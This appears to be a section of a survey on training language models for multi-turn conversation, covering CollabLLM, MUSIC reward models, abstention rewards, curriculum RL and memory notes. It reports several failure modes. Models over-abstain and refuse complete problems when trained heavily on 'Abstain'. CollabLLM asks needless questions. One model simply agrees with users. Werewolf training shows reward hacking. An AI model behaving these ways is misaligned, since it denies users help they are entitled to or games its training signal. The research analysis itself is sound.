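### What 201 people thought of CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Each person spent at least eight turns writing a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. They rated the conversation every three turns, and rated the document and the whole experience at the end.

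Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and participants spent 10.4% less time. Around 57% gave their document one of the highest ratings, compared with 39% for the original model. CollabLLM's users also took 15.6% less time than those whose model was only prompted to ask questions, which implies that the prompt alone made sessions about 6% longer than with the original model.

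Ratings taken during the conversation fell between the sixth and ninth turns with the original model but rose with CollabLLM. They also rose with the prompted model, though from a lower level, so a prompt was enough to reverse the decline. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while another praised CollabLLM for raising points they had never thought of.

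These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the benefit of looking ahead. The participants didn't try a model trained on immediate rewards, so some of the improvement may come simply from training on writing tasks. They also judged their own documents, and if they were split evenly, each group had only 67 people. Conversations had to last at least eight turns, which suits an assistant that asks questions, but most chatbot conversations are much shorter.

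CollabLLM also asked too many questions. Wu and colleagues tested the version trained on programming with ambiguous and clear questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model, but answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4%. At these rates, CollabLLM makes the right choice more often than the original only if more than about a third of the questions are ambiguous. Some participants in the user study also said that it asked them to repeat information they had already given.

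### Teaching a reward model to judge more than the last turn

All these methods depend on whatever scores the finished conversation, and reward models have a similar last-turn problem. In standard preference data, the two conversations in a pair usually differ only in the final reply, so a reward model trained on such pairs gets little training in detecting a contradiction between the second and fourth turns.

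Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, generate pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. They take the opening of an existing conversation and have Gemini 1.5 Pro continue it twice, writing both the user's and the assistant's messages for up to five more turns. In the worse version, Gemini secretly changes each user request slightly and answers the changed request. The replies still read well but repeatedly fail to address what the user asked.

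The reward model then learns from these pairs in the usual way. If it gives two conversations the scores $R$ and $R'$, its predicted probability that people prefer the first is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R-R')}}$$

For example, a two-point lead means a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the known preferences as probable as possible.

Li and colleagues trained a reward model on about 31,000 of these pairs and 73,000 ordinary ones. They used it to choose the best of two, four or eight replies at each of three turns in 1,000 simulated conversations. Gemini judged the finished conversations better than those guided by a reward model trained on ordinary pairs alone, and the advantage generally grew with the number of replies to choose from. Accuracy on RewardBench, a mostly single-turn test of reward models, also rose from 85.7% to 87.2%.

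This test shows that the new reward model can pick better replies given what has already happened. It doesn't test whether the model can predict what a reply will lead to, because the model chose each reply based only on the conversation up to that point. The artificial flaw is also narrow, so a reward model that has learned to spot answers to the wrong question may still miss flattery or a gradual change of character. Since Gemini wrote the training pairs, played the user and judged the results, human ratings of longer conversations would be a useful check.

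### Rewarding a model for waiting

Sharded tasks make training on whole conversations easier, because a program can check the final answer. But rewarding only correct answers may encourage a model to keep guessing. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, also rewarded waiting. They withheld part of the problem in some training conversations, and in those the model earned a point only if it wrote "Abstain" instead of an answer.

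They also lengthened the conversations in stages. The model first trained on complete problems, and its average reward on these set a baseline. It then trained on problems split into two pieces, then three, and so on up to five, moving up a stage whenever its average reward reached 80% of the baseline. Starting with long conversations would have produced few correct answers and therefore few rewards to learn from.

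Over four kinds of task, Qwen3-8B's average SHARDED accuracy rose from 50.6% to 60.6%, or from 62.6% to 75.1% of its CONCAT accuracy. It also recognised incomplete problems in 73.4% of cases, up from 33.5%. Training the same model to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro left the ratio of SHARDED to CONCAT accuracy almost unchanged at 62.7%, perhaps because Gemini itself loses accuracy in sharded conversations.

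The amount of practice at waiting mattered a great deal. These are the results for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B:

| Practice conversations with missing pieces | SHARDED as a share of CONCAT | Incomplete problems recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

When half of the practice was waiting, the model refused to answer even when it had every piece of the problem. Writing "Abstain" is much easier to learn than solving a problem, so a model that earns the same reward for both tends to abstain. The threshold for advancing to the next stage also worked best at an intermediate level. Requiring the model to match its full single-turn baseline left it stuck for more than 1,000 steps, while letting it advance at 60% of the baseline lowered the share to 40.9%.

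"Abstain" is also a poor reply to a real user, who needs to know what is missing. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen and colleagues instead trained models to ask for specific details once the conversation made clear which details were needed. They then used each model as its own teacher. One copy read all the pieces in a single message, while a second copy, the one being trained, read the same pieces over several turns along with its own earlier replies. Training brought the second copy's probabilities for each word of the final answer closer to the first copy's.

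This approach closed 75 to 100% of the gap between CONCAT and SHARDED on maths in all five models, and shortened conversations by 17 to 33% in four of them. After a short round of extra training on final answers, Llama 3.1 8B also improved from 31.4% to 62.0% on sharded database queries and from 45.0% to 84.9% on software commands. Accuracy on maths stayed similar when the simulated user gave wrong values and corrected them later, although Chen and colleagues call that test preliminary.

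Zheng and colleagues object that methods like these don't directly correct the middle replies, where the errors begin. Their method, MAIGO, also trains on one randomly chosen middle turn in each conversation. It gives less weight to a reply that differs a lot from what the model would have written without seeing its earlier replies, since such a reply may be a poor example. The results for MAIGO and those in *Found in Conversation* come from different mixtures of tasks, so it isn't clear how much training on the middle turns helps.

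Another option is to train the model to keep notes. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026), the model rewrites a short memory at every turn and works from that instead of the full history. Reinforcement learning with this memory recovered up to 60 points of the drop on sharded maths problems and did better than training on the full history. The skill carried over to harder maths and to long documents without further training. The memory could still preserve a wrong assumption, as ordinary summaries do, but training rewards the model only if its notes lead to the right answer.

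### When a good ending rewards a bad turn

A single score at the end of a conversation doesn't show which replies earned it. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *One Model, All Roles*, where one model played every participant in group conversations and learned from the outcome. In Werewolf, a party game in which hidden werewolves try to outlast the villagers, one side or the other always wins, however badly it plays. The winning side therefore earned rewards even for nonsensical turns, such as repeating the game's instructions or mixing several languages in one message.

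This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets high rewards without doing what its developers intended. Jiang and colleagues began with examples of good play, used GPT-5 to cancel the rewards for poor turns, and stopped training when too many turns failed this check. Without these measures, training produced little of value. In effect, they brought back a judge of single turns, but as a filter for obvious faults rather than as the main goal.

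REFUEL assigns credit to individual replies better because it compares two conversations with the same history up to the chosen turn. Their scores can still differ because of chance variation in later turns. If one reply is worth half a point more than another, and chance moves each final score by about two points, it would take around 130 pairs to measure the difference to within a quarter of a point. REFUEL generates only one pair per history, so it relies on the model generalising across similar conversations. This noise is greatest for early replies, which have the most turns after them.

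### Simulated users that reward questions

A model can also learn to suit its simulated user instead of real people. In the document task, CollabLLM's simulated user could see the finished article and was told to be vague at first and save effort, so nearly every sensible question could get a useful answer. Real users may not know what they want, or may have already said it, so the simulation probably overstates the value of asking. We would expect such training to produce the unnecessary questions that CollabLLM asks.

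Tests that don't use the training simulator are the best safeguard. The user study is one such test, and its results support CollabLLM overall but also revealed the repeated questions. Gao and colleagues' test with questions from existing datasets is a weaker safeguard, because those users couldn't respond to the model.

### The price of playing conversations out

Training on the last turn requires generating two final replies for each comparison, or none if the dataset already contains them. For a five-turn conversation, REFUEL needs eight replies on average, five for the first version and three for the second, plus about six messages from the simulated user. For a 50-turn conversation, it would need about 75 replies, and the model would have to process a longer history with each turn.

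Looking only a few turns ahead limits this computation. CollabLLM uses three continuations of two turns each, so scoring a reply requires at most six further replies, however long the conversation is. But the reward misses anything that happens later, such as a problem that an early assumption causes ten turns on.
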